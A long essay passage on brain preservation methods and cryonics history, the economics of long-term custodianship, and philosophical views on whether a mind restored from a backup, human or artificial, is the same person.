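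Without antifreeze compounds called cryoprotectants, ice crystals would tear the tissue apart. Cryoprotectants replace much of the water, and if their concentration is high enough and the cooling fast enough, the tissue hardens into a glass without forming crystals, a process called vitrification. Molecules in the glass hardly move, so decay practically stops.

Small pieces of brain can work again after cryopreservation. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) soaked slices of mouse brain a third of a millimetre thick in increasingly strong cryoprotectant, cooled them with liquid nitrogen and stored them for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another. A burst of stimulation also produced a lasting increase in the synapses' response, which is widely thought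 to underlie learning. The response rose to 138% of its starting level, compared with 158% in fresh slices, a difference that was not statistically significant.

German and colleagues also vitrified whole mouse brains, but only one attempt in three produced usable tissue, and they tested slices cut from those brains rather than a living mouse. These slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours regardless. The researchers say their results have limited implications for cryonics because their tissue had not suffered the damage that occurs around death.

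Larger brains have the further problem that they shrink, because water leaves through the walls of their blood vessels faster than cryoprotectant can enter. According to *Honey I shrunk the brain*, they lose half their weight or more, and the tissue becomes too compressed for anyone to trace individual nerve fibres through it. The cryobiologist Greg Fahy and his colleagues recently tried to reverse the shrinkage in rabbit brains by washing out some of the cryoprotectant. Recognizable neurons and synapses reappeared, but when the team washed out more, some neurons burst.

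Fahy's team also examined samples from a 73-year-old man with cancer, whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died and was not treated until three hours afterward. After four years in liquid nitrogen, his cells regained their normal shapes when partially rehydrated. The team concludes, in an abstract reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, that vitrification preserves the fine structure of human brains largely intact. *Honey I shrunk the brain* is rightly more cautious, because Fahy's team looked at the rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which cannot show whether the wiring is traceable.

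Many cryonics patients are probably in worse condition than this man. Mike Darwin, a veteran of the field, writes in *Decompacting Identity* that cryoprotection in today's patients is suboptimal and that large amounts of ice form.

### Fixing the brain first

Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation avoids the shrinkage by fixing the tissue chemically before adding cryoprotectant. A technician flushes out the blood and pumps in an aldehyde, such as glutaraldehyde, which links neighbouring proteins and holds the tissue in place. The technician can then add cryoprotectant over several hours, slowly enough that the brain does not shrink, before cooling the brain for storage.

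Fixation preserves the shapes of cells and their connections, and probably most of the proteins and other large molecules. It destroys the differences in electrical charge across cell membranes, and no known means could make the cells work again. A vitrified brain might conceivably be revived, but a fixed one would be useful only to someone who could read its structure and build something from it, such as a brain emulation. Fixation therefore suits people who want a backup better than people who want to be revived in their original bodies.

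The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 and offered prizes for preserving a whole mammal brain well enough that its connectome could be traced and would very likely last a century. A researcher at the company 21st Century Medicine, who later founded the start-up Nectome, won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit brain and the large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig brain. Gizmodo reported that the large-mammal prize was $80,000.

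Nectome's founder describes the judging in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Hayworth watched for three days while the researcher preserved, vitrified and rewarmed both brains, and he sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers before leaving them unwatched. He then imaged pieces from randomly chosen regions himself, at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres. He and Sebastian Seung, another neuroscientist, traced neurons through the images and agreed that the method had met the standard. Nobody could have imaged the whole pig brain, so the result rests on samples.

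The animals were unconscious but alive when the pumping began. With people, the law requires the team to wait until a doctor declares death, and the tissue deteriorates quickly after that. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* reprints the abstract of Nectome's 2026 preprint on pigs, which puts the limit at about 14 minutes between cardiac arrest and the start of the blood washout. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that brains treated after about 18 minutes showed clear cell breakdown.

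The best human brain that Nectome's founder has preserved came from a 46-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS, who had chosen medical aid in dying. Perfusion started about 90 minutes after his death. Hayworth looked at the images and did not think the connections between neurons could be traced, and the founder says the same of every other human brain preserved after an appreciable delay. Nectome therefore plans to serve terminally ill people who use medical aid in dying, with a team standing by. *Huge leap for brain preservation* quotes Borys Wróbel of Nectome, who says customers would donate their bodies to research and the company would keep them "essentially indefinitely".

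Nectome's competitors accept longer delays. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical fixation at $45,000, most of which pays for technicians to fly or drive to the customer. The procedure often happens at a funeral home, so it will frequently start well after Nectome's time limit.

### When the information is gone

Doctors usually declare death when the heart has stopped for good or the brain has stopped working. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a different criterion, information-theoretic death, which occurs when the brain structures that hold memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover the information even in principle. A shredded letter, for example, is still recoverable if every strip survives, though rebuilding it may take years. It is unrecoverable if a different letter would have left exactly the same remains, because no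 technology could then determine which letter it was.

The criterion makes death a question of physics rather than of whether today's medicine can revive someone. Death by this criterion cannot yet be diagnosed, because neuroscientists do not know exactly which structures hold memory. There is good evidence that memory does not depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* points out that surgeons sometimes cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact. Roundworms trained before cryopreservation still showed the learned behaviour after revival, although *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that no independent group has repeated the experiment.

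For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of these, 33 were specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. The main question was how likely it is that a brain *successfully* preserved by the aldehyde method retains enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median reflects a divided field more than a typical opinion.

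| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Are memories stored mainly in connections and synaptic strengths? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could a complete snapshot of a brain's structure reveal a specific memory? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| Could an emulation built from a preserved brain reproduce its long-term memory behaviour? | Median probability 40% |
| The same, with recordings made while the animal was alive? | Median probability 62% |
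| When will someone first emulate a human brain? | Median estimate about 2125 |

The memory specialists' median answer to the main question was 30%, against 50% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 12% of the invited specialists and 7% of the other invitees took part. The invitation did not mention brain preservation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts volunteered in large numbers. However, all three researchers favour preservation. Kendziorra runs a cryopreservation company, McKenzie has publicly argued for preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book in favour of it, *The Future Loves You* (2024).

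*According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* reports a later survey that asked 334 American doctors how likely preservation is to keep enough information for revival under the right conditions. Formosa Deportiva gives the median as 25.5%. Both surveys assume good preservation, which few people get. A neuroscientist could answer 75% to the main question and still think that a brain fixed two hours after death had lost almost everything.

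### What happened to the bodies

Preserved people need long-term custodians, and the early ones often failed. In the 1960s and 1970s, the cryonics promoter Robert Nelson froze nine people and kept several in a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. IFLScience's *Cracked bones and decaying sludge* quotes an account that he appears to have let four bodies thaw by the end of 1971. By the time the public learned of the vault in 1979, the bodies in it had thawed and decomposed. According to Time's *The Rip Van Winkle Wrinkle*, the company storing them had gone broke and its liquid nitrogen had been cut off.

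The families of three of the dead had paid a total of $31,294. According to the newsletter *Cryonics*, a Los Angeles court in 1981 awarded relatives about thirty times that amount, $928,594, against Nelson and a mortician. The tissue could not be restored. Nelson said that "there was no money."

James Bedford, who in 1967 became the first person frozen in this way, had better luck. According to Smithsonian Magazine, his son kept him at a succession of places for about two decades before handing him over to Alcor. Bedford is still frozen because his son continued to look after the body and pay for its storage.

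Providers no longer depend on relatives in this way. Customers pay in advance, often through life insurance, and the provider invests the money as an endowment, according to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*. Alcor keeps its storage fund in a separate trust, which makes it harder for the operating company to spend the money or for its creditors to seize it.

An endowment has to earn enough every year to cover storage. Suppose storage costs $1,000 a year. At a return of 2% above inflation, $50,000 pays for it forever. If the return falls to 1%, the same fund runs out after about 70 years. Someone preserved in 2026 would lose their storage around 2096, almost three decades before the neuroscientists' median estimate for the first human emulation.

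The custodian could also fail for other reasons, such as fraud or a change in the law. If the chance of failure is 1% each year, a person preserved in 2026 has a 37% chance of still being in storage in 2125. At 0.1% each year, the chance is 91%. Cryonics organizations are too few and too young for anyone to know which failure rate is closer to the real one.

Chemically fixed tissue lasts much longer than unfixed tissue if cold storage fails. Cryonics vessels use no electricity, but staff must top up the liquid nitrogen, and unfixed tissue rots once it warms. In a demonstration for Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, Nectome preserved a rat five minutes after its heart stopped, then kept half of the brain at −32 °C and the other half in an oven at 60 °C overnight. Critch picked slices with a random number generator and had an independent laboratory image them.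 He judged both halves traceable, with almost no difference in quality, and recommended an investment of $550,000. Nectome's founder estimates that the night in the oven was equivalent to at least a week at room temperature. The custodian would therefore have some time to repair a failed freezer, which matters a great deal if the failure is part of a wider catastrophe.

### How a digital backup would differ

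A custodian of digital backups would face the same financial problem, because someone has to pay for a dormant person who cannot complain, move elsewhere or earn money. Dormant people would also depend on how the law classifies them and on an institution that may change owners and purposes many times before anyone restores them. At Chatsworth, nobody outside the vault could see that the bodies had thawed, which suggests that a custodian in trouble may hide the loss of its backups for years.

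Outsiders could check a digital backup. A custodian who claims to hold Ada's file can prove it by answering random questions about its blocks, and an auditor checks the answers against her hash tree. No comparable test exists for a preserved brain. Darwin could examine the bodies of three cryonics patients only when staff were removing their heads for separate storage, and *Postmortem Examination of Three Cryonic Suspension Patients* (1984) reports that he found fractures in all three. A technician can sample brain tissue, but this destroys the sample and reveals little about the rest.

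The larger difference is that a preserved brain cannot be copied. A second copy of a digital mind in another city greatly reduces the risk of permanent loss, as the earlier calculations showed. The Cryonics Institute's 250 patients are all in one town in Michigan, so a single fire or bankruptcy could end all of their chances of revival. A custodian also cannot encrypt a brain, so whoever has the tissue when the technology to read it arrives can read it.

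One small advantage of a preserved brain is that its information dates from the moment of death. The person would lose perhaps the last few hours, since recent memories probably depend on activity that preservation stops. But preserving a brain at death requires a team at the bedside, so it helps nobody who dies in a fire, a war or any other sudden disaster.

Cryonics and brain preservation add nothing to a civilization's resilience yet. If a catastrophe happened tomorrow, the people in storage could not help the survivors, who would have to rebuild industry and then develop the technology to revive them, which nobody has now. That would change if someone successfully scanned a preserved brain, because the data could be copied like any other file.

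### Preserving people now

The case for offering brain preservation now is that dying people cannot wait for better technology. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* notes that 57 million people die every year, and argues that offering them the option is ethical as long as a minority of neuroscientists expect it to have some value and society can sustain it. The survey results easily meet the first condition. The essay also suggests that people with some hope of returning may find it easier to refuse painful and futile treatment at the end of life.

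Sceptics can reply that the chance is much smaller than 40%. Even with that figure and excellent preservation, a 1% yearly risk of custodial failure over a century reduces the chance to about 15%. This estimate also leaves out whether anyone in 2125 would pay to scan and run a stranger, and whether the result would be the same person. Preserving one brain also costs $45,000. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that its top choices save a life for roughly $5,000, so the same money could save about nine people who are certain to benefit. Most customers would probably not have given the money away, but the comparison matters if governments or donors are asked to pay.

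For most people who die today, the delay before treatment probably determines whether preservation can work. A brain left for two hours at room temperature may already be beyond recovery, in which case storing it would preserve very little. The odds look much better for a terminally ill person who can choose the time and place of death, but that person has to give up the remaining days or weeks of life. The methods are improving, so a healthy person has no reason to choose a provider forty years early, apart from the risk of dying unexpectedly.

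## Whether the restored mind is the same person

Suppose Ada's custodian backs her up on Sunday night and a fire destroys her running copy on Thursday. A month later the custodian starts Sunday's backup. The woman who wakes up has Ada's memories and character and believes that she is Ada. Even if she is conscious, people could disagree about whether Ada survived, and some of them would be answering different questions.

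They might be asking whether the restored woman is numerically the same person as Ada. Derek Parfit explains the term in *The Unimportance of Identity* with two white billiard balls, which may be exactly alike, and so qualitatively identical, but are still two balls. People might instead be asking whether the restored woman has what matters in survival, meaning whatever makes living on worth wanting. Or they might be asking whether Ada had reason to care about this woman as she cared about herself, for example by dreading the woman's pain as her own.

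For someone who falls asleep and wakes up the next morning, the answer to all three questions is yes, so nobody needs to separate them. After a restoration, the answers can differ from one another, and they might also be different for Ada on Sunday than for Ada on Thursday.

### Theories of personal identity

On the psychological view, a person goes on existing as long as somebody is psychologically continuous with them. Applied to Ada, the argument is:

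1. Anyone who is psychologically continuous with Ada is Ada.
2. The state in the backup came from Ada's mind on Sunday and produced the restored woman's mind, so she is psychologically continuous with Ada.
3. Therefore the restored woman is Ada.

Premise 1 needs a restriction, because the custodian could start the same file on two machines. Premise 1 would then imply that both women are Ada, although they are two people. Defenders usually add the condition that nobody else is continuous with Ada at the same time. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Eric Olson repeats a common complaint that this condition is arbitrary. One copy has no effect on the other, so it is odd that starting a machine in Chile could stop a woman in Norway from being Ada.

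Philosophers call theories that tie a person to a body or a brain biological. Olson's argument against uploading is of this kind:

1. A human being is a material thing, most likely an animal.
2. A material thing can replace all its parts over time, but it cannot lose them all at once and go on existing.
3. Uploading sends information to a computer and leaves the matter behind.
4. Therefore no human being can move to a computer by uploading.

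Olson points out that nobody could send a shoe or a dog by telegraph.

Under Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from 1981, a later person is Ada if she developed out of Ada, is close enough to her and is closer than anyone else. Nozick's example was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who scattered when the Nazis came to power. If a few members kept meeting in Istanbul, they could rightly call themselves the Vienna Circle, unless a larger group was doing the same in America. David Chalmers notes in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this.

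Parfit used a case of fission to argue that identity is not what matters in survival. Surgeons move the two halves of a patient's brain into two new bodies, and both people wake up with the patient's memories and character. If only one half had survived, the patient would have had everything that matters in survival. The patient's relation to the person with that half is the same whether or not the other half survives. So the patient still has what matters when both halves survive, even though one person cannot be identical to two.

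Parfit calls what matters in survival relation R. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* define R as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, and point out that R, unlike identity, can branch. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering last Tuesday. Continuity is a chain of overlapping links, which can connect an eighty-year-old woman to a child she no longer remembers being.

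Some philosophers accept branching identity, the view that a person's consciousness can continue in two successors, neither with a better claim to be the original. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends this view for an upload that leaves the brain unharmed. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* accounts for branching by distinguishing types from tokens. *Moby-Dick* is a single type with millions of printed tokens, and Ada might be a type too. Mark Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, holds that uploading preserves the type but loses the token, and that it may still be worthwhile. Jonah Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which the leading theories deny.

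Olson objects that people fall asleep and learn things, while abstract patterns don't change. This is a serious problem for anyone who says that Ada literally is a type, but less so for someone who says only that she cares about having further tokens of her type.

### Chalmers's arguments about uploading

Chalmers gives one argument for pessimism about uploading and one for optimism. In the pessimistic argument, a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed and a computer runs the scan. There are then two people, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave on the computer, and it seems natural to say that only BioDave is Dave. DigiDave would have been exactly the same if the scan had destroyed the brain. So, on this argument, he would not have been Dave in that case either, and destructive uploading is a form of death.

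In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does the same job, so after 100 months none of the original brain is left. It is hard to believe that any single replacement kills Dave, since the surgeons could work in smaller steps, down to single neurons, and ordinary brains lose neurons all the time. If Dave is the same person after each step, he is the same person at the end. The surgeons could also work faster, over hours or seconds, or even replace the whole brain at once.

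The optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether a person survives uploading reach contradictory conclusions, so at least one of them fails. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is that a scan that leaves the brain intact is a case of fission, in which the original person survives as both the biological and the digital person. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that gradual uploading has intermediate stages that carry identity from the brain to the computer, which instant replacement lacks. Chalmers leans toward optimism but would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading.

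Philosophers are divided on personal identity. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned toward the psychological view and 17% toward the biological view. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38% said the traveller survives and 31% said the traveller dies. Among supporters of the psychological view, 67% chose survival, while 70% of supporters of the biological view chose death. In the 2020 edition, which included a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, about 27% chose survival and 54% chose death.

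### Why restoration is a separate case

Uploading changes what a mind runs on, but Ada ran on chips both before and after the fire. Someone could therefore believe that uploading kills the biological human but that the resulting emulation survives a restoration. Olson's view does not readily settle Ada's case, because she was never an animal. If she were a particular set of chips, she would have died in the fire. But she would also have died every time custodians moved her to another machine, as they routinely do with running software.

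Chalmers's safest method, gradual replacement, is not available after the fire because it needs an original that is still running. Custodians could do something similar beforehand by running a live mirror of Ada at a second site. A fire at one site would then leave half of her hardware working and her mind uninterrupted. Unlike restoration from a backup, this could count as survival even under a theory that requires some of the same matter, much as people can survive losing half of their brain.

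Restoration also involves a lost interval, which uploading need not. Parfit's Branch-Line Case involves one too. A scanner on Earth records a man without destroying him, and a machine on Mars builds his Replica. The man then learns that he will die of a heart attack in a few days, while the Replica can expect another forty years. Parfit accepts that the Replica is someone else, since the man can talk to him and the Replica feels nothing when the man pinches himself. But Parfit denies that the man's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death, though that conclusion seems natural. In a 1987 reply, Parfit has the Replica tell the man not to worry, because the Replica will look after his children and write the book he had planned.

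Ada is in the man's position from Monday to Thursday. Her branch splits from the backup on Sunday night and ends in the fire. Unlike the Replica, her backup is not running while she is alive, so it cannot comfort her or hear what happened that week.

On Sunday night, Ada bears relation R to the restored woman as fully as she bears it to herself on Monday. By Thursday she no longer does, because nothing she thought or did after Sunday affects the restored woman's mind. The only link between them goes back to Sunday and then forward again, rather like the link between sisters who shared a life until then. The newsletter Exolymph (2016) makes this objection to the idea that soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, arguing that the soldier still dies because going back to an earlier copy is not continuing to live. The objection is much stronger for the soldier on the battlefield than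 for the same soldier on the evening of the backup.

Parfit compared the Branch-Line to the effect of some real sleeping pills, which leave a person awake for a while but erase the memory of that time. Someone who has taken one is also on a short branch, because nobody will remember those minutes, yet few people would say that this person dies on falling asleep. The comparison makes the loss of four days seem mild, but it is less persuasive to a biological theorist, because the person who took the pill wakes up with the same brain.

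The psychological view can treat Ada's case as amnesia, because no two copies of her ever ran at once and its no-branching condition is therefore met. One could say that Ada lived until Thursday, did not run for a month and woke up having forgotten four days. But if the custodian had started the backup on Wednesday, there would have been two women for a day, and the fire would have killed one of them. The restored woman would have woken with the same mind in either case. It is hard to believe that a day of overlap turns amnesia into death, and this is a good reason to agree with Parfit that identity matters less than it seems to.

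David Lewis answered differently in 1976, arguing that two people can share the earlier part of their lives. Olson compares them to railway lines that share a track before they separate. On this view, two people lived Ada's life until Sunday, and one of them died on Thursday. This removes the contradiction, but it implies that Ada's data contained two people for years, when everyone, including Ada, would have counted one.

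### From one second to thirty years

| View | Ada loses one second | Ada, at sixty, returns to her backup from age thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological, with no branching | Ada has forgotten a second | Either Ada has forgotten half her life or the view needs a limit on forgetting |
| Closest continuer | The restored woman is Ada | She is Ada only if someone of thirty is close enough to someone of sixty |
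| Parfit | Nothing important is missing | Much of what mattered to the woman of sixty is gone |
| Branching identity | A branch one second long has ended | A branch thirty years long has ended, and the woman of thirty continues |
| Lewis | Someone who lived one second longer has died | Someone who lived thirty years longer has died |
| Material continuity | On new hardware, she is a new person | The same |

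As a rough model, suppose that 5% of a person's memories, plans and traits change each year. If Ada's backup was made four days before she died, the restored woman would share about 99.9% of them with Ada at her death. If it was made thirty years before, she would share 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The share falls below half after 13 and a half years, but nothing special happens at that point, so a theory that requires a sharp limit has to set it arbitrarily.

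An ordinary woman of sixty also shares only 21% with herself at thirty in this model, but an unbroken chain of small changes connects the two. If she dies at sixty and a custodian restores her from a backup made at thirty, no such chain leads from the woman who died to the restored one. The restored woman would never have heard of her grandchildren. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* treats survival as a matter of degree, which fits the numbers better than any cut-off.

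Olson proposes a test for whether a copy has what matters. Kidnappers scan him, create a computer person with his mind and let him choose which of them to torture. Even if he were completely selfish, he says, he would much rather they tortured the copy, and he suspects he would then be indifferent to its welfare. He concludes that uploading does not preserve what matters, though he admits he is not very confident and may be wrong about his own interests.

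If someone threatened to hurt either Ada on Thursday evening or the restored woman next month, Ada on Thursday would probably choose, as Olson would, to have the restored woman hurt. On Sunday night, before the backup, the choice is harder, since both women will remember making it. The test shows that people prefer the pain to fall on a copy when the original will also be there to feel it or escape it. It does not show how much the copy is worth to someone who will otherwise have no future. A theorist could say that a copy has what matters only when there is no original. Olson replies that no philosopher he knows of has held this, because it would make the value of a person's future depend on whether somebody else exists.

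### Further cases

Suppose that after a war, staff at vaults in Norway and Chile each restore Ada, a digital mind, from Sunday's backup without knowing about the other restoration. Olson imagines a similar case with a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica to question, to avoid interrogating Wittgenstein himself. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself back to attract visitors. Both societies would have to follow the same procedure, so it is hard to say what would make one result a replica and the other Wittgenstein.

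If branching ends identity, neither of the two women is Ada. The woman in Norway might also have been Ada for a year, then stopped being Ada, without feeling anything, when someone in Chile started the other copy. On the closest-continuer theory, neither woman is Ada if the copies are equally close to her, but if Chile had a newer backup, the woman there would be Ada. On Parfit's view, Ada has what matters in both women, and on the branching view of identity, both continue her. Survivors with poor communications would probably create many such pairs by accident, and only on the last two views could each restored person know who she is without first searching the world for another copy.

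Suppose a false alarm starts Ada's backup while she is still running. Nearly everyone would say the uninterrupted woman is Ada. Chalmers finds it natural that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and uninterrupted running would favour the original Ada in the same way. The case is harder if the original had been cut off at a remote site and believed dead. Her friends might welcome the restored woman as Ada for a year and then hear from the original. Closest-continuer theorists would have to say either that the friends were mistaken all along or that the restored woman stopped being Ada when the original was found, though nothing about the restored woman had changed.

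Restoring a mind after a thousand years raises fewer problems of identity than it seems to. In Parfit's story of the Teletransporter, which the lecture slides *Puzzles of Survival* reproduce, the traveller is unconscious for about an hour but seems to wake a moment later. If an hour without experience does no harm, it is hard to see why a longer gap should. Chalmers says that an optimist would regard a person reconstructed from old records as waking from a long coma. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argue that uploading puts a gap in a person's existence and that material things cannot have such gaps. Olson says he cannot understand this argument. If Corabi and Schneider are right, a gap of a month ends a person's existence just as a gap of a thousand years does. Ada would still lose her friends and the world she knew, unless the custodians restored those too.

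Finally, suppose that 1% of the backup is damaged. People lose roughly a tenth of the neurons in the outer layer of the brain between the ages of 20 and 90, so losing 1% at random is comparable to seven years of ageing, and nobody thinks that people cease to exist by ageing seven years. Random damage of this size would leave Ada the same person on nearly any view that allows restoration at all. Where the damage falls matters more than how much there is, and losing the 1% that held her memories of her children would be far worse. The type theory must also tolerate some damage, because strictly speaking a damaged file is a token of a different type. Readers already do this with novels when they count a misprinted edition of *Moby-Dick* as the same book.

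### Whether physics allows an exact copy

Every case so far assumes that a custodian can copy a mind. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explores the possibility that physics forbids exact copies of brains. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics states that no process can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Measuring the system reveals only a little of the information in the state and destroys the rest. If a person's choices depended on states like these, no scan could capture everything that produces those choices.

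Aaronson suggests that some quantum states might have persisted since the Big Bang without passing through anything a predictor could have measured, so nobody could calculate even the odds of what they will do. He calls these states freebits. A freebit might affect a few molecules near a sodium channel in one neuron, and chaotic activity in the brain might amplify this effect until it changed a decision. His idea does not require the brain to be a quantum computer. He does not think it is one, and he considers the evidence overwhelming that it stores information classically.

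Physicists could refute the freebit idea by tracing every relevant state back to a measurable source, such as the sun. The idea also requires the amplification to happen quickly and without leaving other large traces that a predictor could read. Aaronson remains sceptical and describes the essay as an exercise in seeing how far the idea can go.

If a person's behavior depends partly on quantum states that cannot be copied, people might be able to travel as information but could not back themselves up exactly. Quantum teleportation can send an unknown state to another place, but the sender's measurement destroys the original, so two copies never exist at once. An ordinary backup of a human brain could still preserve the person's memories and character, because the brain stores those classically, but it would lack microscopic details that might have affected what the person did next. That loss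 is minor on the psychological view, since Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard already accepts an emulation that does something the original might have done. It matters much more to anyone who thinks a copy must respond to every situation exactly as the original would.

The no-cloning theorem does not protect a mind that already runs on an ordinary computer from being copied, because its state consists of classical bits that anyone with access can copy. Aaronson's idea therefore casts doubt on backing up a biological human, but hardly any on restoring Ada.

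### What the individual is in an artificial mind

Ada is at least one person with one history, but for an artificial mind built on a language model, it is unclear what there is to restore. Companies run the same weights in many conversations at once, and one set of weights can produce many different characters. Suppose Clio, an engineer, is such a system. She has worked at a power station for three years, keeps notes between sessions and has colleagues who know her well.

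| What Clio is | When she ends | What a backup needs | Two restorations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | When nobody has a copy of the weights | The weights | One individual, active in two places |
| A running instance | When the conversation or task closes for good | The weights, the whole conversation and her notes | Two individuals with a shared past |
| A character | When nothing can produce the character any more | Enough to recreate the character, perhaps on other weights | Two performances of one character |

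If Clio is her model weights, a company that stores copies of them in five countries has already made her very hard to kill. But the weights contain no record of her three years at the power station. She would also be every other assistant that runs on the same weights, and two of those assistants could tell customers opposite things at the same moment, which would be strange if they were one person.

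The running instance seems closer to what people mean by a person, though it is difficult to define. Jonathan Birch warned in 2025 that users have the illusion of talking to one companion throughout a conversation, when data centres in different places may compute successive replies. The instance is therefore hard to identify with a piece of hardware. Chalmers argued the same year that people talk to something more like a virtual instance or thread, which the software carries from one machine to the next. Losing either the weights or the text of the conversation would end that thread.

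Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On that view, restoration is easier, perhaps too easy. If the company had retired Clio's weights, a newer model could read her notes and carry on in her manner, and her colleagues might accept it as Clio. But the diary model described at the start of the discussion of backups could also write like the diarist, and hardly anyone would say it was the diarist.

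For a long-running system with its own notes, the instance together with its notes is the best of the three candidates, because only it has a continuous history that other individuals don't share. A custodian who is unsure can avoid choosing by storing everything that any of the three would need. Even then, an instance that starts afresh from the weights and reads the notes learns about its past much as a person with amnesia learns from a diary, while one that resumes from its saved state continues from where it stopped.

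### Survival or replacement

| View | What a mass restoration would be |
|---|---|
| Psychological, with no branching | Survival, as long as only one copy of each person runs at a time |
| Closest continuer | Survival for everyone with a recent enough backup and no closer rival |
| Parfit | About as good as survival after a short lost interval, and less good after a long one |
| Branching identity, and the type view | Survival, though each branch that lived through the lost interval has ended |
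| Lewis | Survival for one person and death for another who shared the same past |
| Material continuity | Replacement by very similar people |
| Further fact | Nobody could tell |

On the further-fact view, which 12% of philosophers in the 2009 survey favoured, identity depends on something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul. A restored population would behave the same whether or not this further element was also restored.

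These doubts affect the earlier calculations about copies. Suppose Ada's running copy has a 1% chance of destruction each year and she considers it 40% likely that restoration is survival. With enough backups, the chance of losing her data is close to zero, but she should still put her yearly chance of dying at 0.6%, and more backups would not lower it. A live mirror with its own independent 1% risk would lower it to about 0.006%, because both running copies would be lost together in only one year in 10,000. A catastrophe that destroys every running copy removes this advantage, so the philosophical doubt matters most for mass restoration.

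Chalmers expects that if people see friends and relatives go through gradual uploading and behave normally, most will come to regard it as survival. Mass restoration would probably persuade people too, since nearly everyone would wake up remembering the evening of the backup and feeling that they had survived. That feeling is poor evidence of survival, because a replacement with the same memories would feel it just as strongly. The people who lived through the days after the backup would be best placed to object, but they would no longer be running.

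## What is lost when a mind that can be restored is destroyed

The fire harmed Ada even if the woman who wakes a month later is Ada, and how much depends on what makes death bad. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, discussed this in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* when he published *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). He said that death is usually bad for several connected reasons, including that it may involve suffering and that it irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity. An emulation that dies and returns "minus the memories since last backup" has what he calls a partial death, which seems to him less bad.

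Nagel's *Death* (1970) argues that death is bad because it deprives people of the life they would have had, not because being dead is bad in itself. Epicurus thought that being dead could not harm anyone, because only experiences are good or bad for people and the dead have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) explains that his argument fails if other things matter too, such as whether people get what they want. Backups raise another difficulty for Epicurus, because on his view the fire did Ada no harm, yet restoring her would do her a lot of good by letting her enjoy things again. It would be odd if reversing a harmless event helped her so much.

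| What makes death bad | What restoration repairs | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Removes the memory of it | The pain still happened |
| Loss of future experience | Nearly all of it, if the restored woman's future counts as Ada's | The ties to her last days that would have shaped it |
| Loss of a unique person | Everything up to the backup | Whatever was new about her afterwards |
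| Frustrated plans | Older plans that can wait | Newer plans, and any that had a date |
| Grief of others | Most of it, once she returns | Grief in the meantime, and that of people who met her after the backup |

The fire takes away what the lost days would have led to, such as Ada using a skill she had begun to learn or seeing a new friend again. It cannot undo her enjoyment of dinner on Tuesday.

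### Shriya's lost months

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a partial death in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*. Two conscious AI persons, Shriya and Alaleh, move in next door, and each pays for an expensive backup once a year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup and feeling as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Alaleh tells her what she missed, and she has to retake her knitting course. When Schwitzgebel asks whether anyone should mourn, one reader replies that of course they should, since people mourn broken mugs and wasted afternoons.

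The loss is greater when the backup is older. If Shriya had been unable to afford one for ten years, she would return as a woman of 25 instead of 35. If her last backup dated from when she was five, her destruction would be much more like an ordinary death. The five-year-old might be happy, but that does not show that the adult lost nothing. Nagel describes an intelligent man whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant, and argues that the man he used to be is unfortunate even though the infant is not.

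Schwitzgebel also asks which possessions, obligations, and credit or blame carry over to the restored Shriya. She keeps her possessions, because this kind of death does not trigger inheritance. If she promised in July to lecture in China, he thinks perhaps she should go, but maybe not if the backup was five years old. He leaves open whether she should accept a Nobel Prize for work she did after the backup, or go to prison for a crime she committed in July. She could argue that if someone had started the March backup in a second body immediately, that woman would be innocent of whatever the first Shriya did in July, and that her own case differs only because the second body came later.

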